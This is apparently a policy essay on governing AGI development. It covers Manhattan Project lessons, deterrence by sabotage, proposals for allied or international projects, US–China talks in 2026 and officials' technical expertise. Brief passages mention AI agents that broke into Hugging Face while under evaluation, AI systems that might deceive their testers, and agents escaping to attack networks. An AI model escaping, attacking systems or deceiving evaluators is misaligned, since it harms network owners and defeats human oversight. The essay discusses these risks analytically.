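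Some who stayed tried to influence how the government would use the bomb. In June 1945 a committee in Chicago under the physicist James Franck sent a report to the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson. It opposed a surprise attack on Japan and proposed a public demonstration instead. That month a panel of four senior project scientists advised that no demonstration was likely to end the war. In July the physicist Leo Szilard and 69 others signed a petition asking President Truman to give Japan full surrender terms and a chance to accept them before using the bomb. The petition never reached Truman, and according to Ord, Groves responded to it by acting against Szilard and firing many of the signatories. The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki three days later.

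The project still had a military purpose after Germany dropped out, because Japan kept fighting. Franck's group also asked the government to change how it used the bomb, not to close the laboratory. So this is weak evidence about whether leaders would stop a project they believed might kill everyone, though Compton, at least, said he would have.

The Manhattan Project is better evidence that a project can continue after the reason for starting it has gone. The Americans spent about half of the total budget in 1944, and by the end of that year much of the remaining work was already under way. Szilard later said that James Byrnes, soon to be Secretary of State, had argued that Congress would want to know what it had got for $2 billion. Truman also faced a diplomatic deadline, because he was about to meet Stalin at Potsdam. If the Trinity test had slipped, he would have started negotiating without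 knowing whether he had a bomb. Germany, by contrast, gave up while its programme was small and success looked distant.

An AGI project would therefore need to decide early what would make it stop, and give the decision to stop to someone who would not be embarrassed by the money already spent. Stopping the Manhattan Project might also have only delayed the bomb. *Reflections on Making the Atomic Bomb* suggests that without the project, the bomb would have been built several years later, probably in several countries at about the same time.

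### Spies at Los Alamos

Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist who had settled in Britain, joined the British bomb programme in 1941 and moved to Los Alamos in August 1944. He gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Theodore Hall, another physicist, and David Greenglass, a machinist, passed on information about the same design. Earlier, in September 1941, John Cairncross, private secretary to a British minister, had sent Moscow a summary of the report that Briggs had filed away. By 1943 the Soviets had learned from spies that a reactor could run on natural uranium and make plutonium for a bomb.

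The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, four years after the American Trinity test. Ord reports that historians often credit spies with saving the Soviet program one to two years. By that estimate, the American lead would have been five or six years without them, so spying shortened the lead by a fifth to a third.

The project's security officers worked hard but watched the wrong people. When Rotblat asked to leave, they produced a thick file accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secret of the bomb, which he easily disproved. Fuchs, who was spying for the Soviet Union, stayed until 1946. Even the secrecy revealed information, since Soviet scientists noticed in 1940 that prominent American physicists had stopped publishing.

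Ord concludes that a developer with security as tight as Los Alamos's would still lose key ideas within two months to two years. A project that raced ahead and planned to do its safety research at the end might have lost its lead by then. Theft could be even more damaging with AI. The Soviets had to find uranium and build reactors before they could use what Fuchs gave them, but a country that stole a model's weights could run the model as soon as it had enough chips.

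### What went well

Groves and Oppenheimer were exceptionally good managers, and the difference between the Briggs and Groves years shows how much depends on who is in charge. Groves also had enough money to try several methods at once. The project developed a uranium bomb and a plutonium bomb in parallel, by very different routes, and the United States used both in war, three days apart. The project also absorbed the British programme, which had already corrected a basic American mistake about how a uranium bomb would work. The merger brought in the Soviet spy Klaus Fuchs, but Ord doubts that the Americans could have finished during the war without British help.

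Some of the safety work was also impressive. The physicists investigated Teller's fear immediately. Engineers at Hanford built the world's first remotely operated plant, with early closed-circuit television, which protected workers from intense radiation and helped the plant make plutonium. Yet the same site released iodine that it could have contained by letting the fuel cool for longer, which would have delayed production. The project seems to have been much better at precautions that helped the schedule than at those that slowed it down.

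### How far does the comparison with AI go?

The Manhattan Project had a clear target, and a single test could show whether the bomb worked. No single test could show that a system is AGI, or that it is aligned. The physicists could also use well-understood laws to put an upper limit on the danger of igniting the atmosphere. AI researchers have no comparable theory for calculating the chance of losing control of an AI system.

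The Manhattan Project also did not have to take over an existing industry. There was no atomic bomb industry in 1942, and the government built most of the factories from nothing. An AGI project would start with companies that have customers, shareholders and their own plans. Chessen and Martell argue that the methods behind modern AI have spread around the world since 2017, so an attempt to restrict access to them would probably fail and hold back American progress. They also point out that AI has many uses while the bomb had one, which makes AI harder for a government to keep to itself.

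AI could be safer than the Manhattan Project in one respect. In 2022, Ord expected less of an arms race because the world was not on the brink of total war. But in 2024, a congressional commission recommended a programme to race for AGI.

Finally, a bomb does nothing until somebody sets it off, so the Americans could have finished theirs, stored it and spent years debating whether to use it. An AI system can do harm before anyone decides to release it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were still under evaluation at the time. An AI system might also be able to deceive the people testing it, whereas Daghlian's plutonium, though deadly, could not falsify the readings on his neutron counter.

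## How would rival states respond to a state project?

The main safety argument for a state project is that it could put one country far enough ahead to slow down when the work became dangerous. That depends on how other countries respond. If China answered an American project by merging its own laboratories, the extra lead could disappear. China could also respond by attacking the project, which would start a war.

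### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the usual case for racing to superintelligence is self-defeating. That case assumes that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage over all others, and that governments understand this and care above all about their own survival. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions only for the sake of argument.

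A state project could lead to war. Nuclear-armed states avoid attacking each other mainly because the victim could retaliate, so a decisive advantage would have to include a way of preventing retaliation. A rival that expected an AI system to provide this would have good reason to attack the data centres and chip factories first. It might use hackers or conventional weapons and hope that the war stayed small.

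The United States could avoid an attack if its rivals didn't realise what superintelligence could do, but then it would have nobody to race against. It could try to hide the project, but the electricity, the chips and the movements of researchers would probably reveal it. China might also hold back from attacking if it expected to win, but the race would have to be so close that neither side had time for safety. Better security against Chinese spies wouldn't solve the problem, because China would have more reason to attack if it couldn't keep pace by stealing the research.

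The same assumptions make loss of control more likely. A decisive advantage probably requires very rapid improvement in AI, because rivals would have time to catch up or intervene if progress were slow. Rapid improvement would also leave researchers the least time to develop new methods of control. A project to defend democracy might also end it, because anyone who could overpower foreign armies could probably overpower the institutions of their own country.

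### Would both sides rather hold back?

Katzke and Futerman conclude that each government should prefer that nobody builds superintelligence. They call the situation a trust dilemma. In their example, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state that expects its rival to hold back should therefore hold back too. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each state would do better by racing whatever its rival did.

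Suppose a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability p. The state's expected payoff is 10p if it holds back and 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, if it races. Holding back is better whenever p is above one ninth, or about 11 percent. On these figures, even poor inspections could support an agreement. But the result depends heavily on the payoff for racing alone. If that payoff were 9 instead of 2, the threshold would rise to 50 percent, and if it were above 10, racing would always be better.

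Another of their examples shows how a cautious government could still decide to race. In it, the United States thinks it has a 90 percent chance of controlling a superintelligence. If it doesn't build one, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will, which it considers just as bad as losing control of its own. It builds because the risk is 10 percent if it does and 20 percent if it waits. An agreement would have to cut the chance of a Chinese superintelligence below 10 percent to change that decision. The decision would also change if building carried an additional 20 percent chance of a disastrous war, which would raise the total risk of building to 28 percent.

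The assumption most open to doubt is that AGI would give a state a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman say such an advantage would require an extremely rapid leap in military capability and a way to defeat nuclear deterrence. If AI spread gradually through armies and economies, other states could keep up. An attempt to defeat deterrence would have to be nearly perfect, because a few missiles that survived on submarines could destroy several cities. Chinese models were only months behind American ones in 2026, so no such leap had happened yet, though automated research could produce one.

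If AGI would not give a state a decisive advantage, states have much less reason to race or to attack a rival's project. But governments act on what they believe, and Chinese leaders might wrongly conclude that an American project was about to make their nuclear weapons useless, especially if American officials kept saying that it would. A state project could therefore cause a war even if superintelligence was decades away.

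### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang think that great powers would stop each other from getting that far. Hendrycks directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They call their theory Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

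A state has reason to fear a rival that is close to superintelligence, whether the rival keeps control of the system or loses it, so it will disable the project if it can. The rival knows this and has little reason to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on a project that others will disable. Hendrycks and colleagues believe that relations between the AI powers already work this way, and that this deterrence could delay superintelligence without a long treaty negotiation.

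The attacks they describe form a ladder, from quiet spying to open war.

| Step | Examples | What the target might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading researchers' messages or hacking their phones | Nothing |
| Covert sabotage | Corrupting a training run, making chips fail more often | A disappointing model or unexplained faults |
| Overt cyberattack | Disabling a data centre's cooling or power, deleting code | Obvious damage, perhaps with no clear culprit |
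| Physical attack | Destroying data centres or their power plants | An attack on its territory |
| Wider hostilities | Attacking many data centres, threatening targets unrelated to AI | The start of a larger war |

The theory requires data centres to remain vulnerable. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles. Building one underground would take three to five times as long and cost several hundred billion dollars, and saboteurs could strike during construction. They want governments to agree not to try to protect their data centres from attack, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences in 1972.

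Each side also needs to know where the other's large data centres are and whether they are serving customers or training a dangerous system. It must know, too, that the other is ready to attack. At first most of this information would come from spies. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of sabotage would later persuade governments to accept inspections, because a government that could show its data centres were harmless would be less likely to lose them.

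By this reasoning, a Manhattan Project for AI is an especially bad idea. Rivals could easily spot a huge desert compound by satellite and strike it, and its stated purpose would confirm their worst fears. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that such a project would typically lead to "extreme escalation".

### Would the threat work?

A rival may not notice the dangerous work in time. Data centres that train frontier models look much like those that serve customers, and satellites may be unable to detect a better training method. If AI research ran at ten times its normal pace, a spy's month-old report would also be missing ten months of ordinary progress. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that developers are easy to spy on, since one unknown flaw in a phone or in the messaging program Slack can be enough to gain access. They also suggest that AI systems could inspect code on site and report only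 whether it broke the rules. That could work at known sites, but it wouldn't reveal hidden ones.

Attacking a data centre also risks escalation. The data centre may run hospital software, banking systems and a military programme as well as AI, so the country that lost it might not believe that the attack was only about AI. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that governments agree in advance on what each step of the escalation ladder means, develop better cyberattacks so that they don't need missiles, and build data centres far from cities. These measures would reduce deaths, but they would not stop the victim from retaliating against the attacker's data centres or other targets.

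Secret sabotage avoids some of this risk, but it is a poor deterrent. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs often fail unpredictably, which helps to hide an attack, but a developer who mistakes the attack for a bug might just start again. The punishment is also much milder than in nuclear deterrence, where a government that strikes first can expect to lose its cities. Here it would lose only a project, and a government that expected to dominate the world if the project succeeded might take that risk.

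It is also unclear what would trigger an attack, because AI capability rises a little with every model, whereas a nuclear explosion is easy to recognise. Hendrycks and colleagues are most worried about fully autonomous AI research, as distinct from research in which AI only assists people. A rival that waited until AI led all of a company's research might wait too long. But if it attacked when AI led 26 percent, the estimated share at Anthropic, it would be attacking a company that sells software to the public. Hendrycks and colleagues agree that governments would have to define and communicate thresholds, but they do not specify the numbers.

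The standoff is meant to give governments a reason to accept inspections and eventually joint off-switches, not to last for decades. If it worked, no state project could gain a long lead, and the main safety argument for having such a project would fail. If it failed, a state project might succeed, but only after years in which a rival could have misread the project.

### An allied project

A government could try to reassure others by sharing control. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes four institutions that would build on each other. Each country would first regulate its own frontier developers. An International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would then set common standards and check compliance. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, members would refuse to sell advanced chips to countries that did not take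 part. Finally, the United States, its allies and the leading companies would train frontier models together.

The model for this partnership is the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies share the cost of an American-led project. The allies would probably have no votes. The United States would consult them before deciding, and they could withdraw their money, staff and chip-making equipment if they objected. The partnership would not need a law against rival projects, because manufacturers would sell it the best chips first, and perhaps exclusively, while everyone else would get the previous generation.

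Belfield ranks private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. The allied project comes first on five, including safety and peacefulness, but last on feasibility. The national project comes first only on security, and it comes last on peacefulness. These rankings are one researcher's judgments. Part of Belfield's reasoning is that an American president would struggle to plan a surprise attack in secret if several allies had to know about every large training run. The partners would also write risk assessments for each other, and could show edited versions to China.

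### An Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes giving the allies more power in a project modelled on Intelsat, which the United States and other countries set up in 1964 to run communications satellites. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would ban frontier training outside the project, which would hire one or more companies to do the work.

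The United States would hold 52 percent of the shares, and the other eight founders would hold 15 percent between them. Countries that agreed not to train frontier models would share 10 percent, and the project would sell the remaining 23 percent to other countries and to companies. Votes would be proportional to shares, except that companies would get none. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as what goals to give the AI or when to release a model, would need two thirds of the votes and the consent of two thirds of the founders.

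The draft treaty attached to the proposal leaves out the founders' consent. Without it, if companies bought all 23 percent and the rules counted only voting shares, the United States would hold 52 of 77 votes, about 67.5 percent, and could make every major decision alone.

As a physical safeguard, half of the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for all the data centres. If the technology allowed it, the project would also encrypt the model weights and give each founder a piece, so that using them would require the agreement of two thirds of the founders. These measures would guard against an American takeover only if American engineers couldn't secretly bypass them.

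Forethought also proposes that the project fund training runs perhaps three or ten times as large as companies would otherwise attempt. This would bring AGI sooner, which Forethought accepts in exchange for a lead long enough to pause and resume development. It tentatively considers an international project the best feasible option, but worries about bureaucracy and power concentration.

Under the proposal, China could buy shares in the project but would not be a founder. Countries that stayed outside and stopped training frontier models would get limited access to the project's AI, a share of the profits and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. The Chinese government could still see this as a better-funded American project. The proposal would reduce the danger of an American dictatorship more than the danger of war with China.

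### Who could stop the work?

A joint body that included China and gave it the power to halt the work could address that fear more directly. Belfield describes chips that would begin a frontier training run only after every party had approved it with a cryptographic key, which would give each party a veto. Engineers have not yet built this feature into the most advanced chips.

| Arrangement | Who decides | How it limits rival projects | China's position |
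|---|---|---|---|
| National project | One government | Rules and chip supplies at home | Rival |
| Belfield's partnership | The United States, after consulting allies | Priority or exclusive access to the best chips | Excluded, but able to monitor |
| Intelsat for AGI | The United States for most decisions, two thirds of votes and founders for major ones | Members ban frontier training outside the project | May join, but not as a founder |
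| MIRI's treaty council | The United States and China by consensus | Worldwide limits on training | Equal power to block |

If the members of a common project must all approve every training run, any one country can block a run, but if they must all agree before stopping a project that is already running, any one country can keep it going. A common project intended to prevent accidents should therefore stop unless its members agree to continue. However, a country that had fallen behind could then use its veto to catch up, by claiming to see dangers that weren't there.

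### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the United States, which led the world in atomic technology, offered to share control of it. Bernard Baruch, representing the American government at the United Nations, proposed an international authority that would own or control all dangerous atomic work, from uranium mines to reactors, and inspect every country. Violators would face swift punishment that no member of the Security Council could veto.

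The two sides disagreed about the order of events. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to inspectors while the Americans kept their weapons and the knowledge of how to make more. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed instead that countries ban and destroy atomic weapons first and settle the controls later. He also refused to give up the veto, since America's friends could easily outvote the Soviet Union. In July, during the talks, the United States tested two atomic bombs in the Pacific.

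At the end of December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further, because the Soviet Union could block it in the Security Council. A few days before the vote, Soviet physicists had started their first reactor.

Better terms might not have saved the plan, because Stalin wanted a bomb of his own. But proposals for an American-led AI project repeat part of the problem, because China would have to stop training frontier models now in return for profits and promises that an American-led organisation would deliver later. China would also give up more by stopping than the Soviet Union would have, since Chinese AI developers trail by months, while the Soviet Union tested its first bomb more than three years after Baruch's speech. This time, however, the leader has a selfish reason to offer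 better terms, because an uncontrolled superintelligence would endanger its maker too.

### The United States and China in 2026

When President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi Jinping agreed to seek "strategic stability". In *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, Liu (2026) compares the two governments' accounts and finds that Washington presented it as a package of practical deals, while Beijing presented it as a doctrine for the whole relationship.

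Xi's visit to Washington in September produced an agreement between the two countries to hold talks on AI's risks and benefits by November and to create a channel for reporting serious incidents, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Ahead of the next summit, to be held in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would include sharing methods for testing AI, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

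A direct channel could prevent some of the misunderstandings that make sabotage dangerous. If an American agent escaped and attacked a Chinese network, Washington could say quickly that it was an accident. But Berkowitz notes that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to disclose. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that in mid-November public statements still didn't specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

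Al Jazeera's *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi both rebuffed calls from the American technology industry to slow AI development. In Shenzhen on November 19, Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control, while Trump opposed global rules, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes further than Xi's 2024 agreement with President Biden on human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but it doesn't limit what either country may build.

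Chips remain the main dispute. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists export controls among the unresolved issues. *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (CNA, 2026) reports that new American curbs on AI chips were already testing the improved relations. These curbs slow Chinese developers, but they also give Beijing a reason to doubt that an American-led organisation would share its benefits fairly.

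There is little public evidence that China has a single national AGI project. Its government supports chipmaking and the use of AI throughout the economy, while many companies compete to build models. It has also presented itself abroad as a partner for poorer countries. In 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization with headquarters in Shanghai, and in July 2026 it formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026). A secret programme could exist, and American intelligence was slow to learn that Germany had given up on the bomb. But if the United States justified its own project by pointing to a Chinese one, it would be responding to something that nobody has shown to exist, and it might cause China to start one.

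Asia Times also reports that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington had asked for the AI talks because it feared that China was gaining the upper hand. If China's leaders believe this, they have less reason to attack an American project and more reason to try to beat it. That would lead to a close race, and Katzke and Futerman warn that neither side in such a race has time for safety.

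## Do officials understand AI well enough to govern it?

Whichever route a government takes, its officials have to make technical judgements, such as where to set a compute threshold or whether a rival's data centre is dangerous. Many critics doubt that they can. The strongest form of the argument runs like this:

1. Most of the officials who would decide AGI policy don't understand how frontier models work or what they may soon be able to do.
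2. Good AGI policy depends on that understanding.
3. Officials who lack it can't make up for it by taking advice, because they can't tell good advice from bad.
4. They will therefore often get AGI policy badly wrong.

Officials could pass unworkable rules, which developers either can't follow or can satisfy without making anything safer. Or they could recklessly race to build AGI without seeing the danger. Critics often treat these as one problem, but they need different remedies. Engineers in government could fix a badly drafted rule, but they would do little to restrain a president who wanted to win a race to AGI, and might help speed up development.

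Ignorance also doesn't explain which mistake a government will make. An official who knows nothing about AI could ban too much after a frightening incident or approve everything to please investors. The mistake depends on pressure from voters, donors and rival states, so the argument has to account for that pressure as well as for what officials know.

### Who has made the argument

In their 2015 survey, Sotala and Yampolskiy observe that legislation tends to lag behind technology and that lobbying shapes the resulting laws. They also cite John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, as an opponent of regulating AGI. In *Accelerating AI* (2010), McGinnis argues that the government "lacks the knowledge" to write clear requirements for a safe AI project, or even to define what a finished safe system would look like. He thinks this might rule out a prize for building one, since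 a prize needs a measurable goal. He wants the government to fund safe AI much as it funds medical research, with panels of computer and cognitive scientists choosing the projects.

That proposal weakens the claim that officials can't use advice. If scientists can judge whether a project has appropriate safeguards, they could also advise a regulator. McGinnis might answer that mistakes do less harm when the government gives grants, because a bad grant wastes some money while a bad licence can approve a dangerous model. But his case against regulation also assumed that people could do AI research "in a garage", which is a poor description of frontier training in 2026. He relied on the Singularity Institute for the idea of safe AI, and he read it as wanting government not to interfere. The institute, now called MIRI, wants a worldwide halt.

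McGinnis makes a similar case in Law & Liberty's *Accelerate Rather than Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, and adds that the United States should give green cards to computer science doctoral students after security vetting. Haney, who trained in law, says legal scholars have told regulators to ignore talk of an "AI apocalypse" and concentrate on more immediate harms. He considers this advice misguided because it overlooks how quickly AI is improving. If he is right, even officials who listen to experts can end up complacent.

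### What elected officials know

The best survey evidence comes from local government. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 elected county, municipal and township officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023. Only 30 percent felt adequately informed to make decisions about AI, while 52 percent did not. Most thought they were unlikely to face such decisions in the next few years, so they had little reason to study the subject.

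The officials' opinions probably changed much faster than their knowledge. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys, and support for government regulation of AI rose from 56 to 74 percent overall and from 43 to 68 percent among Republicans. The share who expected AI's overall effect by 2100 to be negative rose from 35 to 55 percent. Hatz and colleagues can't rule out causes other than ChatGPT's release, but they expect further jumps as AI advances. They also found that 72 percent favoured regulation to ensure that AI systems are "safe, robust, and fair". Nobody has a reliable test of whether a frontier model is safe, so a legislature that simply wrote that goal into law would be passing the kind of rule critics fear.

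This is only indirect evidence about national legislators, who have more staff and can call witnesses to hearings. A few know the subject well, such as Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a master's degree in artificial intelligence. Many local officials admitted they were poorly informed, which is also somewhat reassuring because people who know their limits are more likely to ask for help.

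Congress founded the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to advise it on science and technology. The OTA had about 140 staff and a budget of roughly $22 million a year when a new Republican majority closed it in 1995. Its critics called it slow and said that other bodies could do the work. Members could use the OTA to check White House claims, but its findings did not always determine how they voted. In 1984, for example, it published a study by the physicist Ashton Carter, later Secretary of Defense, of President Reagan's plan to shoot down Soviet missiles from space. Carter concluded that a near-perfect defence was too remote a prospect to be the basis of national policy, but Congress kept funding the programme. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, set up a larger science and technology team in 2019 that does some of the OTA's old work.

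### The agencies that are supposed to know

Legislators can leave the details to an agency if the agency has people who understand them. In the United States that job falls mainly to CAISI, which has a budget of $10 million a year, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. Anthropic alone spends nearly $10 billion a quarter on compute and infrastructure, which equals CAISI's annual budget about every two hours.

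CAISI has also lacked stable leadership. The administration hired and fired one director within days in April 2026. The next one resigned in July after three months, leaving the head of CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in charge temporarily (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). By August Congress was asking why CAISI had stopped publishing its test results. In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to a report by The Information that Reuters relayed (2026, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*).

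Critics of the move told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or suppress findings that the industry disliked. Others thought the move could bring CAISI more attention and money. Both seem plausible, because testers close to the president are more likely to be heard but also easier to silence. A bill from Obernolte would establish CAISI in law and authorise its funding, which would make CAISI harder for a president to reshape. A House committee approved the bill in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

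The UK AI Security Institute has about eight times CAISI's budget. The British government founded it in 2023, and within two years it had more than 100 technical staff. It has advertised salaries of up to about £145,000, which is high for the civil service but well below what frontier companies pay. Companies have let it test models before release, though the government set it up without legal power to require this. The European Commission's AI Office has that power, but it has to cover much more than frontier safety. It had about 125 staff in 2025, including lawyers and economists. Germany is building a technical body out of two existing agencies, and LawAI reports that it was already working on the safety and security of advanced models by August 2026.

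President Trump's June 2026 order made three agencies responsible for setting up classified tests of frontier models, including the Treasury and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The Brennan Center, a law institute often critical of the administration, says in *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) that the administration had by then cut CISA's staff by a third, forced out nearly all its senior career officials and proposed cutting its budget by another $700 million. It adds that the Treasury lacks the expertise to lead on AI risks.

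US officials in 2026 therefore largely lack technical understanding of AI, but this is partly the government's choice. An institute the size of Britain's would cost about $80 million a year, less than 1 percent of what Anthropic spends on compute in a quarter.

### Can a non-expert recognise good advice?

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how novices can judge experts whose reasoning they can't check directly. They can look at an expert's credentials and track record, what the expert stands to gain, how well the expert answers other experts' objections, and how many other experts agree.

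These checks work unevenly for AGI. Officials can easily find out who pays an adviser, and they can give extra weight to people who argue against their own interests, as the employees who asked for help slowing down their own industry arguably did. Agreement among advisers is less useful because well-informed people disagree widely about the chance of catastrophe. Nobody has a track record of building AGI safely, but officials can ask advisers to predict what models will be able to do in six months and later check the predictions. These checks would expose some salesmen and some alarmists, but they wouldn't settle how hard alignment is.

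Influence may also depend more on access than on evidence. The Brennan Center cites media reports that David Sacks, after leaving his White House job, persuaded Trump to hold back the June order and dropped his opposition once the maximum testing period fell from 90 days to 30. If so, the president's ability to judge advice was a smaller problem than Sacks's access to him, which most advisers lacked.

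### Does good policy need officials who understand?

Legislators who couldn't design a plane or a drug have made flying and medicine much safer by creating expert agencies. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a new reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, received an application to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. American law required the manufacturer to show that a drug was safe, but it let sales begin after 60 days unless the agency objected. Kelsey found the evidence inadequate and kept objecting. In late 1961 doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects, which eventually affected thousands of babies. Kelsey had not predicted this, and the legislators who wrote the law in 1938 had never heard of thalidomide, but they had put the burden of proof on the company and given a qualified person the power to block a drug.

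The Sanders–Casar bill follows this pattern. According to Roll Call, its Department of Artificial Intelligence would have a board of scientific and technical advisers, and companies would submit plans before starting development. But the department would have no accepted test of alignment comparable to the animal studies and clinical records Kelsey could ask for.

Supporters of regulation also point out that the companies don't fully understand their own models. Sanders called it "fairly insane" that the industry doesn't know where AI may go next. This is a good answer to the argument that safety should be left to the companies because they know best, but it doesn't make officials any more capable. No law can make anyone understand what billions of weights are doing, but a government can require companies to report what they do know, such as which training runs they have started, what their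 testers found and which agents escaped.

Some bad rules come from haste more than ignorance. The EU AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" probably doesn't cover the Hugging Face break-in. The Institute for Law & AI says this is because legislators wrote the definition for AI systems, meaning finished products, and didn't adapt it when they added rules for general-purpose models. A careful reader with some technical knowledge could have caught the mistake without knowing anything about AGI.

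### Officials in a simulated crisis

Tabletop exercises give people roles in an imagined emergency and record what they do. The longest-running one about advanced AI is Intelligence Rising, in which teams play governments and AI companies. Over several rounds they choose policies and research priorities, sometimes in secret, and facilitators decide the results. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games over four years. Races between teams repeatedly made the imagined world less stable. Teams often reached international agreements but had trouble making them last. Weak cybersecurity or an unexpected crisis could change the course of a game.

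If people who join a game to think about AI risk still end up racing, better briefings alone won't prevent recklessness. But the evidence is the facilitators' impressions, not a controlled experiment, and most of the players were not serving officials. The rules of a game can also push players to race.

RAND's *Infinite Potential: Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (2025) describes an exercise in which participants played senior US national security officials responding to deadly cyberattacks that AI agents seemed to be carrying out. They had trouble choosing a response because they couldn't tell who, if anyone, was directing the agents. Retaliation makes sense if a hostile state is directing them, but if the agents are acting on their own, that state might be a useful ally. Ministers can easily understand this distinction, but they need a team that can quickly work out which case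 they face.

Exercises with real officials can reveal problems that are not fixed in time. In 2019 the US health department ran Crimson Contagion, in which federal agencies and 12 states responded to an imaginary flu pandemic that began in China. The officials were unsure which agency was in charge and what they could spend. A draft report listed these failings in October 2019, but they had not been fixed when Covid exposed many of them a few months later.

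### "Whoever wins superintelligence wins"

President Trump's remarks at the United Nations in September 2026 are the clearest evidence for the charge of recklessness. He said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", that the United States was leading China "by a lot" and that he would keep it that way. He also repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI, Roll Call reports. The danger in these remarks is that somebody else builds superintelligence first. A government that sees the danger this way has little reason to slow down when it is ahead, which is when slowing down would be easiest.

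A week later he signed an order telling federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The order covers letters, press statements, websites, reports and policy documents, but not old rules, contracts and grants (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). Where it applies, the executive branch "will not acknowledge" the old terms, according to the text quoted in Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026). The order gave the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, until November 28 to propose a legal definition. Until Congress adopts one, "super intelligence" has the existing legal definition of AI. The only consultation the order cites is a poll on Trump's social media account, in which 65 percent of more than 50,000 votes were for "super" over "superior".

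Explaining the name change, Trump said that "artificial" makes the technology sound fake, and a White House fact sheet said that the old name implies the tools merely copy human thinking. The White House's June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, says that American AI leads because the government doesn't burden developers, but it acknowledges that advanced AI raises new national security concerns. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Someone who believed that officials understand AI less well than companies do might recommend the same approach.

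Renaming AI "super intelligence" matters little in law, but it removes the distinction between superintelligence and the AI people already use, which most proposals for a ban depend on. If an official says a treaty should limit "super intelligence", foreign diplomats can't tell whether the official means a hypothetical system or a chatbot. So far the new name seems to have caused mostly confusion. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found in December that some agencies were still saying "AI".

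None of this proves that Trump is racing because he doesn't understand AI. Aschenbrenner, who worked at OpenAI, also thinks the outcome of the race matters enormously. In December Trump said the technology might sometimes be "too super" and that "we have to be a little bit careful". Gold (2026) reports in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that Trump's AI task force has asked the president's council of science advisers to assess three areas of risk, including "model control and accountability". The task force had 120 days from mid-October to finish, and its conclusions will indicate better than a slogan whether the administration takes loss of control seriously.

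### Which policy needs the most expertise?

Supporters of a ban sometimes say that it requires less of officials than detailed regulation does, and that a state project requires the most. The table shows what officials would have to judge under each policy.

| Policy | Main technical judgement | Likely result of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Which events companies must report | Officials miss useful warnings |
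| Licensing | Whether a particular model is safe enough | A dangerous model gets approval, or a harmless one doesn't |
| Ban above a compute threshold | Where to set the limit and when to lower it | Developers legally build what the ban was meant to prevent |
| Ban on dangerous abilities | Whether a model has a forbidden ability | Ordinary products become illegal |
| State project | Whether to take the next step towards AGI | The government causes the catastrophe itself |

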